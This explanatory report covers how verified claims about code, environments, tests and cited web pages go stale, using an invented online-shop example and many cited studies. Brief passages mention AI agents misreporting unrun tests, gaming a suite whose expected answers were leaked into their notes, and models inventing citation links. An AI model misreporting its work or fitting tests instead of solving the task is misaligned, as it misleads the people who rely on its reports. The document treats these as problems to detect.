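# When verified claims about AI work go stale as code and environments change

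## What a verified claim covers and how it stops holding

Software developers check their work before relying on it by running tests, reviewing one another's changes, scoring a system on a set of standard questions (a benchmark), or probing it for dangerous behaviour. Each check supports a statement, such as "the tests pass" or "the model refuses to write malware". A verified claim is a statement that a named check supported at a stated time, for a stated version of the work. The code, data, model and environment keep changing after the check, but the record of the check does not, so it eventually describes something that no longer exists.

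This problem also affects work other than code. In *Agentic Artifact Creation*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that build posters, videos, software and other finished products, and note that a check can go stale as soon as someone revises the product. Little research addresses how long checks stay valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans steps, uses tools and reacts to the results. They counted 105 mainly about how agents behave and 14 mainly about whether that behaviour stays valid over time.

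### The parts of a claim

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores every earlier version of its files. A commit is one saved version, with its own identifier. A test suite is a set of small programs that run parts of the project on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration is the practice of merging changes often and having a server run the test suite on each one. A dependency is anything whose change could alter the result of a check, such as another file, a library maintained by someone else, a setting or a table of data. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's content, so a different hash means the content has changed.

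Suppose an online shop has a payments module, the code that calculates what a customer owes, converts currencies and sends the charge to an outside payment provider. On Monday afternoon, a coding agent finishes a change to this code and reports that all tests pass for the payments module. That sentence is shorthand for a claim with seven parts.

| Part | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Statement | All tests pass |
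| Subject | The payments module |
| Snapshot | Commit a41c, with the libraries, settings and fee table on the test machine and the provider's test server as they stood that day |
| Check | The command that runs the payments test suite |
| Evidence | The command's output: 212 tests ran and 212 passed |
| Checker | The coding agent |
| Time | Monday, 14:05 |

This breakdown closely follows the definition that Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) give in *Assay* for claims about code. They accept as evidence only what a tool observed: the command, its exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), a hash of its full output, and the count of tests that ran. The agent's own statement does not qualify, because an agent that never ran the test suite could have written the same thing. A failed run does count as evidence, and their system keeps it.

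*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) points out that a progress note typically records where somebody checked something, but not the snapshot of the content they checked it against. The omission does no harm until that content changes.

### Five ways to lose support

On Tuesday a colleague edits a rounding function in a different folder. The payments files haven't changed, but they call that function, so the 212 results now describe an older version of the program. Similarly, Alenezi (2026) points out in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* that a later edit to a helper function or a configuration setting can bring back a defect without touching the lines the reviewer commented on. But if the colleague rewrote the shop's entire search page instead, Monday's claim would still be supported as long as payments uses nothing from that page. The size of a change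 and its distance from the module are therefore poor guides to whether the claim still holds.

The environment can also change while the code stays the same. Nobody commits anything on Tuesday, but the payment provider updates its test server, or an administrator rebuilds the test machine with a newer currency library. The commit is still a41c, so comparing commits won't reveal the change. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) lists conditions that determine what a piece of evidence establishes, including the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) and its options, the runtime, the libraries, and the analyses that somebody ran. Knowing the programming language alone isn't enough to identify any of these.

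Suppose instead that the code and its environment both stay the same, and somebody runs the suite again. This time 211 tests pass. The remaining test gives the provider's server two seconds to reply, which is too short on a busy afternoon. Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. If this one fails in one run out of ten, the suite would still produce Monday's clean report nine times out of ten, so that report was weaker evidence than it looked. Agents also vary between runs. Mirto and colleagues observe that an agent may take different paths from the same starting point because the model's output is partly random and its tools are not always available.

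A check can also keep producing the same result after the result has lost its meaning. If somebody deletes the 12 tests that cover refunds from a suite of 212, the next run reports 200 passes out of 200. "All tests pass" is still true, but it no longer covers refunds. A subtler problem arises if the tests stay the same but somebody copies the expected answers into the project notes that the agent reads before it starts work. Until then, a pass was some indication that the code would handle amounts outside the tests. Afterwards, the agent can write code that fits the 212 listed cases and little else, so a perfect score no longer gives that indication. Benchmarks for language models have the same problem when their questions appear in training data.

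Finally, the shop starts selling in Japan. The yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, so every charge must now be a whole number of yen. The 212 tests were good tests for what the shop needed on Monday, and they all still pass, but none of them checks for whole-number charges. Goswami describes a real case from a version of the video game Pong built by coding agents. A new requirement was that the ball's horizontal speed be at least half its total speed, which keeps its path within 60 degrees of horizontal. According to the project's records, the ratio was 0.481 before a repair and 0.500 after it, and the existing 21 tests passed throughout. Those tests were still valid evidence for the old requirement, but the new one needed additional evidence.

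### Stale, false, never checked, impossible to settle

A claim is stale when its evidence no longer matches the present state. A flaky test or a new requirement can undermine a claim without making it stale, because the state that was checked and the present state may be identical.

A stale claim can be either true or false. If Tuesday's edit only renamed a variable inside the rounding function, Monday's claim is stale but still true, and a new run would again give 212 passes. If the edit changed how the function treats half a cent, the claim may now be false. Even while a claim is fresh, someone who reads "all tests pass" as "payments work" can be wrong if no test covered refunds in a foreign currency. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their own system can establish that evidence is current and plausible, but not that it is sufficient.

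Alenezi gives a small example that separates these errors. A reviewer notices that a function for reading order quantities accepts minus three, but it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The first new version changes only the formatting. This alters the lines the reviewer commented on, so a workflow that treats outdated comments as resolved will close the comment, though nobody has tested anything. The second version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so it handles the reviewer's example correctly and still has the defect. In the third version, the programmer moves the check into a helper function and corrects it. In the fourth, somebody edits the helper and the function accepts zero again.

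A person who believed "fixed" at every step would have been right once and wrong three times. The first mistake had no evidence behind it, the second relied on too weak a check, and the third relied on stale evidence. Alenezi proves that when checks always give the same result on the same code, every false verdict of "fixed" involves at least one of these three faults.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, estimated how many errors were wrong from the start and how many came from claims going stale. They studied context files, the plain-text instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of every session, in 3,346 open-source projects. These files contained 41,090 statements about where a file or folder was. The researchers estimate that 2.2% of the statements were real errors, and that about 56% of those errors were already wrong when written. The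 other 44% had been correct and went stale. File locations are about the simplest thing you can say about a program, so the proportions may not carry over to test results or reviews. In this sample, looking only for later changes would have missed more than half of the errors.

Some claims cannot be settled yet. Suppose the payment provider announces new fees but has not published the table. The shop knows that Monday's evidence is out of date but has nothing to run a new check against. Hsu and colleagues call such a claim unprovable and make this a third outcome beside "affected" and "unaffected", because a system with only two answers would force a guess. They also record the strength of the evidence separately from its freshness, so that a thorough check of the old version is not taken for a weaker check of the new one. Alenezi uses "undetermined" for a related case, in which a programmer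 has renamed the function and the check can no longer find it. A person must also judge whether the reviewer's objection was mistaken from the start or whether a change in requirements has made it irrelevant. Alenezi counts neither case as a repair.

### Why a stale claim is hard to notice

A broken program usually produces an error. If somebody deletes a file that the payments module needs, the build stops. Hsu and colleagues describe a case that produces no error. A new version of some reference material arrives with no files added or missing, and the project still compiles, but one entry in a lookup table has a different value. An earlier session had verified a behaviour that reads this entry, and the recorded claim is now false. In the shop, the module would read a fee of 1.9% instead of 1.4% and go on charging people.

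Continuous integration catches part of this because it produces new test results for each change, but only for the checks somebody has set it up to run. A colleague's review, a security audit or last month's benchmark score does not update automatically when a commit arrives, and a change on the provider's server may come without a commit.

Written notes are no better protected against going stale. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) tested written rules for coding agents by changing the code, the knowledge or the evidence behind them in 50 cases. None of the changes triggered a warning, because plain text has no way to detect a change elsewhere. Ghimire and Damian remark that a person who finds a folder missing will probably ask somebody, whereas an agent rereads the same file every session and may act on it without asking. The stale statements that remained at the end of their study had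 gone uncorrected for a median of 59 days.

Acting on old evidence can do damage even when the evidence was accurate. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave a language model short Python programs that were already correct, along with a test report, and asked it to revise them or return them unchanged. When the report described the current program, the model broke 4 of 135 programs. When the report came from an earlier, faulty version but was presented as current, it broke 34. In one case, a program needed a shift of 4 and had once used a shift of 12; after reading the old failure report, the model put the 12 back. The model was small by present standards, with 14 billion parameters, and the programs were single functions. Trials on 24 bugs from real projects found no statistically significant effects, partly because the success rates were too low to reveal much. The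 experiment therefore shows how the harm can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens with stronger agents.

### Why the problem grows with the pace of work

Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in its stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times the daily volume of 2024, although the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

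Human reading has not sped up in proportion. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, said in January that he had submitted 27 proposed changes one day and 22 the next, all written by AI. A colleague who spent eight hours reviewing only the first day's changes would have had just under 18 minutes for each.

Faster work also shortens the time an earlier check stays valid. Suppose, for illustration, that each new commit has an independent 5% chance of touching something the payments module depends on. The probability that Monday's claim still matches the code is 0.95³, or about 86%, after three commits and 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, after 27. It falls below 50% at the 14th commit, which a team reaches in about a week if it makes 27 commits every two weeks, and in about half a day if it makes 27 a day.

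Agents also increasingly both write and read these reports. One agent runs the tests and writes the report. Days later, another returns to the same repository and, as Goswami describes, inherits whatever earlier runs left behind, from passing tests to old analyses. A person might remember that somebody had changed the rounding function in between, but the second agent has only what is in the record.

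## Packages, services and web pages that change or disappear

The commit identifier a41c in the record of Monday's test run identifies the exact text of the shop's own code. The shop also runs code and reads data that other people maintain, which developers usually refer to by names such as "currency, version 2" for a package, "latest" for a machine image, or a web address. A computer uses the name to find the content, and whoever controls that location can replace what is there. A content hash identifies the content itself, so it always refers to the same thing. If the record of a check contains only names, its evidence can go stale even when the shop's code and the record haven't changed.

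### From version ranges to system libraries

Developers publish reusable code as packages on public servers called registries, and an installer program downloads the packages that a project lists. Most version numbers have three parts, as in 2.4.1. By convention, developers raise the first (major) number for changes that may break other programs, the second (minor) number for new features, and the third for bug fixes.

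The shop's dependency list allows any version of the currency package from 2.1 to below 3.0, because its developers want bug fixes to arrive without editing the list. On Monday the newest match is 2.4.1, and the 212 tests run with it. The package's maintainers publish 2.5.0 on Thursday, so an administrator who rebuilds the test machine from commit a41c on Friday gets that version instead. Monday's evidence is now stale, although nobody at the shop has changed a file.

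The currency package depends on other packages, which depend on others in turn. The shop might name 5 packages and end up installing 60. Programmers call the other 55 indirect dependencies, and the shop's developers may never have heard of them. If each of the 60 packages gets a new version every two months on average, one of them changes about once a day.

A lock file closes much of this gap by recording the exact versions of all 60 packages that the installer chose, often with a content hash for each. Later installations use those versions instead of choosing again. But a lock file can't keep a version in the registry. If the maintainers withdraw version 2.4.1, the installation stops, though at least the error is visible. A lock file also covers only the packages that this installer manages. The currency package may rely on a compiled encryption library that came with the operating system,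 and an update to that library leaves the lock file unchanged.

Dependency files often omit much of what a project needs. For *EnvBench*, Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) wrote scripts that read a project's configuration files and installed the right language version and the listed packages. This was enough for 62 of 391 Python projects and 309 of 977 Java or Kotlin projects. Neglect probably doesn't explain the failures, since every project had at least 1,000 commits and recent activity. The Python test was strict, as one missing package anywhere in the code counted as a failure. The researchers had also excluded projects that came with a recipe for Docker, the most common tool for keeping a whole environment unchanged.

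### Rebuilding an old environment

Docker packs an application with its packages, system libraries and settings into a bundle of files called an image. A Dockerfile is the text recipe for building one. A typical Dockerfile starts from a base image such as python:3.13-slim, installs a list of packages and copies in the application. The part after the colon is a tag, which the publisher can move to a newer image at any time. Two people who build from the same Dockerfile a year apart may therefore start from different system files, and each later step that downloads the current version of some software can add more differences. Docker also gives every image a digest, a hash of its contents that always identifies the same image.

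Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed research on Docker and found that some researchers treated a recipe and a finished image as equally good ways to share an environment. To test this, they took the logs of more than 500,000 automated runs on GitHub, picked out the runs that built Docker images, and discarded builds that depended on earlier steps they could not confidently repeat. That left 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, they repeated each build from the original code and settings in a fresh virtual machine, and 3,836 (72%) still worked. They could trace only 43 of the 1,462 failures to a missing base image.

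A successful build can still produce a different environment. The researchers retrieved the original image for some of the successful builds, and in 1,096 cases they could compare the packages in the old and new images.

| How closely the rebuilt image matched the original | Images out of 1,096 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same packages, exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |
| Same packages, same major and minor versions | 271 | 25% |
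| Same packages, same major versions | 406 | 37% |
| Same packages, versions ignored | 573 | 52% |

Nearly half of the rebuilt images had gained or lost at least one package. Most version changes were small. In the median image, 22.6% of packages differed in some way, but this fell below 3% when the researchers ignored the third part of the version number. They compared the contents of the images without running the applications' own tests, so their figures show how often an old test result would be stale after a rebuild, but not how often it would also be wrong.

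Following common advice on writing Dockerfiles, such as naming exact package versions, helped only a little. Malka and colleagues found that how well each Dockerfile followed this advice explained about 5% of the variation in whether its image could still be built. Dockerfiles from Docker's official library, which experts maintain, did better, with 106 of 121 still working. The main sample consists of open-source projects built almost entirely inside Docker, so builds that rely on more outside steps may well do worse.

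In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) had to recreate old environments to test coding agents on real past code changes. For each change, they gave an agent a bare Linux system and the project's code from just before the change. The agent fixed installation errors until the project's tests ran, and often had to add compilers and system libraries that the project's own files did not mention. The researchers turned the successful commands into a Dockerfile, built the image and ran the relevant tests five times. They kept a change only if its tests failed before it and passed after it, while the other tests passed both before and after. They threw out incomplete installations and flaky tests.

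Across the three kinds of task built from past changes, about 10,800 candidates went into this process and about 2,000 came out. Human reviewers later cut these to 450 for other reasons, such as tasks being too easy. The process dropped about four fifths of the candidates, some because the agent could not rebuild the environment and others because the tests were flaky or did not detect the change. Four fifths is therefore only an upper limit on the share of environments that could not be recovered. The Dockerfiles will also age, like the ones Malka and colleagues studied, unless somebody keeps the built images as well.

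One group of tasks in *BeyondSWE* deliberately reproduces the Thursday problem. The researchers took code written for an old version of a widely used package and installed the new version with it. The code is unchanged, but some tests fail until someone adapts it. They collected 178 such cases from 120 projects. In these cases, the new version made old evidence stale and also left the program in need of repair.

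### When the list of known flaws grows

Suppose the shop runs Monday's image unchanged for months. The packages can no longer change, but one of Monday's claims can still become false. A security scanner had reported "no known vulnerabilities" after looking up each package and version in the image in a public database of security flaws. On Wednesday, somebody publishes a flaw in version 2.4.1 of the currency package. The claim is now false, even though the image hasn't changed. The flaw was already there on Monday, but nobody had recorded it.

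The claim therefore depends on the database, which changes whenever somebody records a new flaw. A three-week-old scan does not cover anything added since. Most of the new entries will not concern the shop's packages, but Monday's report cannot show which ones do.

This claim takes little work to revalidate. The package list stays correct as long as the image stays the same, so the shop only has to repeat the lookup, without rebuilding anything or running the tests. However, the shop needs a readable package list. Malka and colleagues used a scanner called Trivy to list packages, and it failed or ran out of time on 20 of their 1,116 pairs of images. Some projects delete the installation records to save space. If a scanner depends on those records, a clean result for such an image is weak evidence, because the scanner may never have looked up the packages inside.

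### Dead links and changed pages

When an AI research agent writes a report with a link for each statement, a reviewer may open the links, agree that the pages support the statements and approve the report. The claim that a source supports a statement then depends on a page that somebody else controls. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways such a page can fail. In link rot, the link no longer leads to the page. In content drift, the link works, but the content has changed so much that it no longer represents what the author cited. They call the two together "reference rot".

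Link rot is easier to measure than changes to a page's content. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center tested whether just under a million pages, collected by a web archive between 2013 and 2023, still opened in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013, about 20% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023. Pew also checked the links on existing pages. About 5% of links on news sites were dead, as were 6% on US government sites and 11% of Wikipedia's references. At least one dead link appeared on 23% of news pages, 21% of government pages and 54% of Wikipedia pages. The study counted a page or link as dead only if an error code definitively showed that the page or its server was gone, and it did not examine changed content.

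Even a newspaper with good archives has dead links in its articles. Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain, writing in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2021, studied links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. According to infoDOCKET's *Link Rot Research* (2021), these articles contained 2,283,445 links to other sites, 72% of them to a specific page. Nieman Lab reported that a quarter of the links to specific pages were dead, including 6% of those from 2018 and 43% of those from 2008.

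To measure content drift, a researcher must know what a page contained when the author cited it. Jones and colleagues began with 1,059,742 links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012 to ordinary web pages rather than other papers. For each link, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy before the article's publication and the first copy after it. If the text of the two copies matched on every measure of similarity, they concluded that the author had seen the same text. About 30% of the links had matching copies. For the 241,091 of these links whose live page still existed, they compared the archived text with the live page and found that 76% of the pages had changed.

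That percentage depends on a strict standard that counted even a small edit as a change. When Jones and colleagues also accepted pages that scored above 80 out of 100 for similarity, about 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 had remained stable by August 2015. Many edits do not matter to the person who cited the page. For example, a project's home page can still serve as proof that the project exists after its news column changes.

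Court opinions allow a more direct test, because a footnote usually makes clear what the reader should find. For *Perma* (2014), Zittrain, Albert and Lessig collected all 555 links in the published opinions of the US Supreme Court. For 353 of them, the web server returned the code 200, which means success. Research assistants opened each of the 353 pages and found the cited material on only 277. About half of the 555 links therefore no longer led to the cited material, and 76 of these failures would have passed an automatic check. Most of the 76 led to a home page or to an error page that the server had wrongly marked as a success.

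The same article gives a loss of more than 70% for three Harvard law journals, but that figure appears too high because it describes a hand-checked sample in which the researchers deliberately included many links with error codes. Among all the journals' links, 60% to 67% returned the success code, and 64% to 68% of those checked by hand still led to the cited material. Multiplying these shares implies a loss of roughly 55% to 62%.

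An unannounced update to a web page is harder to notice than an error page. In a 2009 case, the US Supreme Court cited a Corporation for Public Broadcasting web page for its number of stations and affiliates. The corporation later updated the figures without adding a date, so a reader who follows the link finds a number that differs from the one in the opinion and cannot tell whether the Court made a mistake.

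### Links in AI answers

Links in AI answers can also fail because the model invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to distinguish invented links from links to pages that had disappeared. They tested the links in answers from 10 models and research agents of 2024 and 2025 and found that 5% to 18% did not work, depending on the system. They counted a broken link as rotten if the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, had a copy from any date, and as invented if it did not. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links were broken, and about two thirds of these had once existed. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, the Wayback Machine had no copy of any broken address.

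Rao and colleagues' rule, which classes a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine has no copy, probably misclassifies some pages that really existed. For *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Internet Archive researchers checked Pew's sample against the Wayback Machine. Pew had drawn the general part of this sample from an archive of collected pages, so those pages had existed, but the Wayback Machine had copies of only about half of the dead ones. The rule would have classed the other half as invented. The error could be smaller in Rao and colleagues' study, because pages that AI systems cite may be better archived than a random sample. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to chats that 613 people had donated from four services and to their own tests, and classed only 1% to 2% of cited links as invented.

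A working link does not prove that its page supports the statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that the factual accuracy of two models fell as they made more tool calls, while the share of working links stayed above 92%. A good source can also have a dead link. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a model that cited an official science source, which would have received the best possible rating if the government had not since shut down the whole site.

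Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how citations in AI answers age. The study used AI answers from 2023 for which experts had judged whether each cited page supported a particular statement. In October 2026, Zhang tried to fetch the pages for 6,156 of these statement-source pairs. The page was dead for 11.0% of the pairs, and another 36.4% failed in other ways, mostly because the site refused automated visitors. The remaining 52.6% returned the success code, 200 OK, but many of those responses contained only a bot check, an empty page that needed scripts to load its content, or an unrelated home page. Usable content came back for 40.5% of the pairs.

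Zhang then had a language model judge whether the current page still supported the statement. Among 981 pairs with a usable page and support in 2023, 5.8% had lost that support. When Zhang instead treated every success code as a real page, the apparent loss rose nearly fourfold, to 21.9%, because the model was often judging an error page or a robot test. The 5.8% figure covers only pages that still opened for an automated visitor, and the language model may have misjudged some of them.

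The gap between 5.8% here and 76% in the study of scientific articles is partly due to age, since the scientific links were 3 to 18 years old. It also arises because Jones and colleagues asked whether the text had changed, while Zhang asked whether it still supported a particular statement. A team that stores a content hash of every cited page will therefore get many alerts about edits that do not matter, and somebody will have to reread the pages to find the few that do.

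Simple rules catch most of the false successes. Zhang's best combination of rules flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if a link to a specific page redirected to the site's home page, or if the response resembled what the site returned for a made-up address. It caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones.

### What pinning, storing and archiving can preserve

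Pinning a dependency means replacing a movable name with a fixed version or, more strictly, a content hash. If the shop pins its base image by digest, Docker will either fetch exactly the image from Monday or fail. Pinning does not keep the image available. The build logs that Malka and colleagues used contained the digests of 3,620 original images, 2,079 of which were no longer accessible.

The shop can protect itself against deletion by storing the image on its own server. Stored images take up a lot of space, usually run on only one type of processor, and are hard to inspect or modify. A Docker image also doesn't include a kernel, the core of an operating system, so it uses the kernel of whatever system it runs on. Nor can the shop store the payment provider's test server. Developers often record a server's replies and play them back in later tests. This makes the tests repeatable, but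 they will keep passing after the provider has changed the real service.

Freezing software at one version also keeps that version's security flaws. If the shop pins version 2.4.1 of the currency package, Monday's test results stay relevant, but Wednesday's flaw remains. If it accepts new versions automatically, it gets the repair, but the test results no longer match the version it runs. Malka and colleagues found contradictory advice, with some writers recommending fixed digests and others recommending tags that move so that updates arrive.

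Docker's documentation describes pinning as good practice, and a team can combine it with a tool that regularly proposes new versions. Each update then arrives as a commit and continuous integration runs the tests on it, so the project's history records both the package change and the new test results. This requires steady maintenance, and a team that pins its packages but ignores the proposed updates will keep running software with old flaws. Malka and colleagues also point to the package managers Nix and Guix, which can produce images that run in Docker and for which there is better evidence that old environments can be rebuilt.

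For web pages, the equivalent of storing the image is to archive the page when it is cited. *Perma* describes a service, Perma.cc, that saves a copy at the author's request and returns a permanent link, with libraries sharing responsibility for the copies. Relying on general web archives is riskier. Of the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's full data, the Internet Archive found that 16% were dead but had a copy in the Wayback Machine, about 10% were dead without one, and 18% were still live but had never been copied. Pages that require a login or payment, block robots or depend heavily on scripts are difficult to archive. Jones and colleagues show that a neutrino observatory's home page changed completely within about three months, so a copy from the wrong time would mislead the reader.

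Rao and colleagues tested a different remedy by giving three models a tool that checks links before the answer goes out. The share of broken links in the final answers fell below 1%. The tool helped less in a smaller model, which kept generating addresses the tool had already flagged. Checking links at the time of writing removes those that are already dead or invented, but it keeps no copy of the linked pages for later. The tool also accepts any page that returns the success code, so it can miss the error pages and empty frames that Zhang found.

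Even a perfect archived copy of a web page shows only what the page said when it was saved, not whether that is still true. Suppose the payment provider's website listed a fee of 1.4% on Monday and lists 1.9% today. The copy proves that Monday's reviewer read the page correctly, but the shop has to check the live page to find out what it will pay.

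## Checks that give different answers on the same code

Suppose the shop kept Monday's machine image and runs the payments suite in it again on Friday. The code, packages and settings are identical, but one test fails, the flaky one that gives the payment provider's server two seconds to reply. Nobody can tell from this failure alone whether Monday's claim has gone stale or Monday's pass was luck.

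Developers rerun old tests after each change to see whether anything broke. This practice, called regression testing, assumes that a test always gives the same result on the same code. Luo, Hariri and colleagues pointed out in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014) that flaky tests violate this assumption. But two runs on the same code can take place under different conditions. For example, a provider's server might be idle during one run and busy during the next, and a record of its load would show the difference. Hardly anyone records such details, so a change in the environment can look like randomness in the test.

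### Where the variation comes from

Luo and colleagues examined 201 commits that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. *Empirical Analysis of Factors and their Effect on Test Flakiness* (2019) reports that they attributed 45% of the cases to asynchronous waits, in which a test checks a result before the operation has finished. The payment test has this problem. Another 20% came from concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and the outcome depends on which finishes first. If two refunds read a customer's balance before either writes the new one, one refund is lost. This is called a race condition, and it can be a defect in the program as well as a cause of flaky tests.

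Test order caused 12% of the cases. For example, a test that needs an empty database might fail if it runs after a test that leaves a customer there. Smaller groups involved the network, the clock and randomness. A test that adds one to today's date may fail only on the last day of a month, and a test that picks a random price may fail only when the price needs rounding.

The mix of causes of flaky tests varies between programming languages. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites research on Python projects in which test order caused 59% of flaky tests. Running those tests in a fixed order would make their results repeatable but would hide the interference between them.

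In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016), Micco reported that 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of changes from pass to fail. In *De-Flake Your Tests*, Ziftci and Cavalcanti cite a much lower figure, 4.56% of all test failures at Google over 15 months. The 84% and 4.56% figures aren't directly comparable, because a broken test can fail on every run until somebody repairs it, which adds many failures but only one change from pass to fail.

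Tests written by AI have similar faults. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) used two older language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend the test suites of four database systems, and ran the tests 30 times. For SAP HANA, a commercial database, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with 0.29% of GPT-4o's passing tests and 0.39% of Mistral's. The models' percentages are based on only 5 and 6 flaky tests, respectively. Across all four systems, the models wrote 115 flaky tests, 72 of which checked for rows in a particular order although their queries didn't specify one.

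The models also copied flakiness from the examples they read. When Berndt and colleagues added a coin flip to the existing tests, so that each failed half the time, the models copied it into two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. A team that asks an agent to extend a flaky suite may therefore get more flaky tests.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files from agents' and people's code changes on a much larger scale. It found 0.41 warning signs of flakiness per file for agents and 0.30 for people, mostly random functions and file access. The study did not run the tests, and a test that opens a file can be stable, so this is weaker evidence than repeated runs.

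### What one result is worth

Suppose the shop raises the time limit to three seconds, and the payment test now fails in 5% of runs on working code. It would pass five runs in a row about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Chen and colleagues used five runs to filter out flaky tests, so this test would usually have passed their filter. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) used three runs to screen tasks for training coding agents. Three runs would miss this test's flakiness 86% of the time, but that screen still discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks. The shop needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

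A failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of changes break the payments code, and the test fails on all of those changes and on 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 changes, the 20 that break the code produce 20 failures, and the 980 harmless ones produce 49 false alarms. Only 20 of the 69 failures come from broken code, so the probability that a single failure indicates a real break is about 0.29.

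If the shop reruns the test after each failure, it fails again for all 20 real breaks but for only about 2.5 of the 49 false alarms. The probability of a real break after two failures is therefore 20/22.5, or about 0.89.

This calculation assumes the flaky failures are independent, but often they aren't. If the provider's server is down for an hour, a rerun one minute later will fail for the same reason. Suppose the test still fails falsely in 5% of runs overall, but 80% of false failures repeat on an immediate rerun. About 39 of the 49 false alarms then repeat, and the probability of a real break after two failures is only 20/59, or about 0.34. The shop learns more from a second run on another machine or at another time, provided the two runs don't share the cause of the failure.

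Failures in different tests can also share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects, using records of 10,000 runs of the projects' test suites. It grouped tests that tended to fail in the same runs and found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to a group, and that the groups averaged 13.5 tests. The main causes were network problems and unstable outside services. Ten payment tests that fail together may therefore be evidence of one outage rather than ten separate signs of a defect.

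The same issue affects claims based on a series of passes. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded code changes that the benchmark SWE-bench Pro had accepted, this time with its offline option, which turns off network access. This altered the test conditions for 59 of the changes, and all 59 still passed. If the results are independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%, at 95% confidence. But the 59 changes were solutions to only 25 tasks, and solutions to the same task share tests and often packages. Counting tasks instead of changes raises the upper limit to 11.29% of tasks.

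### Rerunning until the test passes

The most common response to a flaky failure is to run the test again and accept a pass. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, and the system then reports a failure only after three in a row. If the payment test's false alarms are independent, this cuts them from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000, and the system still catches any defect that makes the test fail every time. But rerunning is slow, and in Micco's example a 15-minute test would take 45 minutes to reveal a real break.

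The rule works badly when the defect itself is intermittent. Suppose a race condition in the refund code makes its test fail half the time. At least one of three runs will pass 87.5% of the time, so the defect will usually get through. The team behind Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, reruns a failed test up to five times, and one pass is enough to let the build continue. Under that policy, the same defect would get through 98.4% of the time. If the record contains only the final pass, it looks like proof that refunds work, and a later reader has no reason to check again.

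False alarms can also lead people to ignore real failures. Micco reports that developers at Google sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later realised that their code had caused it. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) used 10,000 Chromium builds to train programs to recognise flaky tests. When the programs called a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time, but they would also have dismissed 76.2% of the failures that revealed real faults.

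Both figures can be true because flaky failures greatly outnumbered real ones, so a program that labels nearly every failure "flaky" is nearly always right. Even perfect recognition of flaky tests would not remove all of the loss, because more than a third of the real faults were revealed by tests that were flaky at other times. The study also counted a fault as real only if the test failed on every rerun, so it classed any intermittent defects as flaky.

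Rerunning a build does not reliably expose flakiness. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 35,634 automated builds that gave different outcomes on the same code. In 10,406 of them (29%), the outcome did not change on the first rerun, and some builds took 20 reruns to give a different outcome.

### Quarantine and rules set in advance

Another response is quarantine, which means moving a flaky test out of the suite that can block a release. Google has a tool that does this automatically when a test becomes too flaky and files a bug report for developers to fix it. Quarantine stops the false alarms without rerunning anything, but Micco warns that it can hide a race condition in the product. Ziftci and Cavalcanti add that a quarantined test may start failing every time, and developers may not notice this among the other failures. Quarantine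 also narrows what "all tests pass" covers, as deleting a test does.

A team can instead decide beforehand how many times to run a test and how many failures to accept. Suppose the shop runs the payment test 20 times and accepts up to two failures. If the runs are independent, a test with a 5% failure rate meets this standard about 92% of the time, and one with a 30% failure rate less than 4% of the time. The accepted failures may not be harmless, so somebody still has to read their logs.

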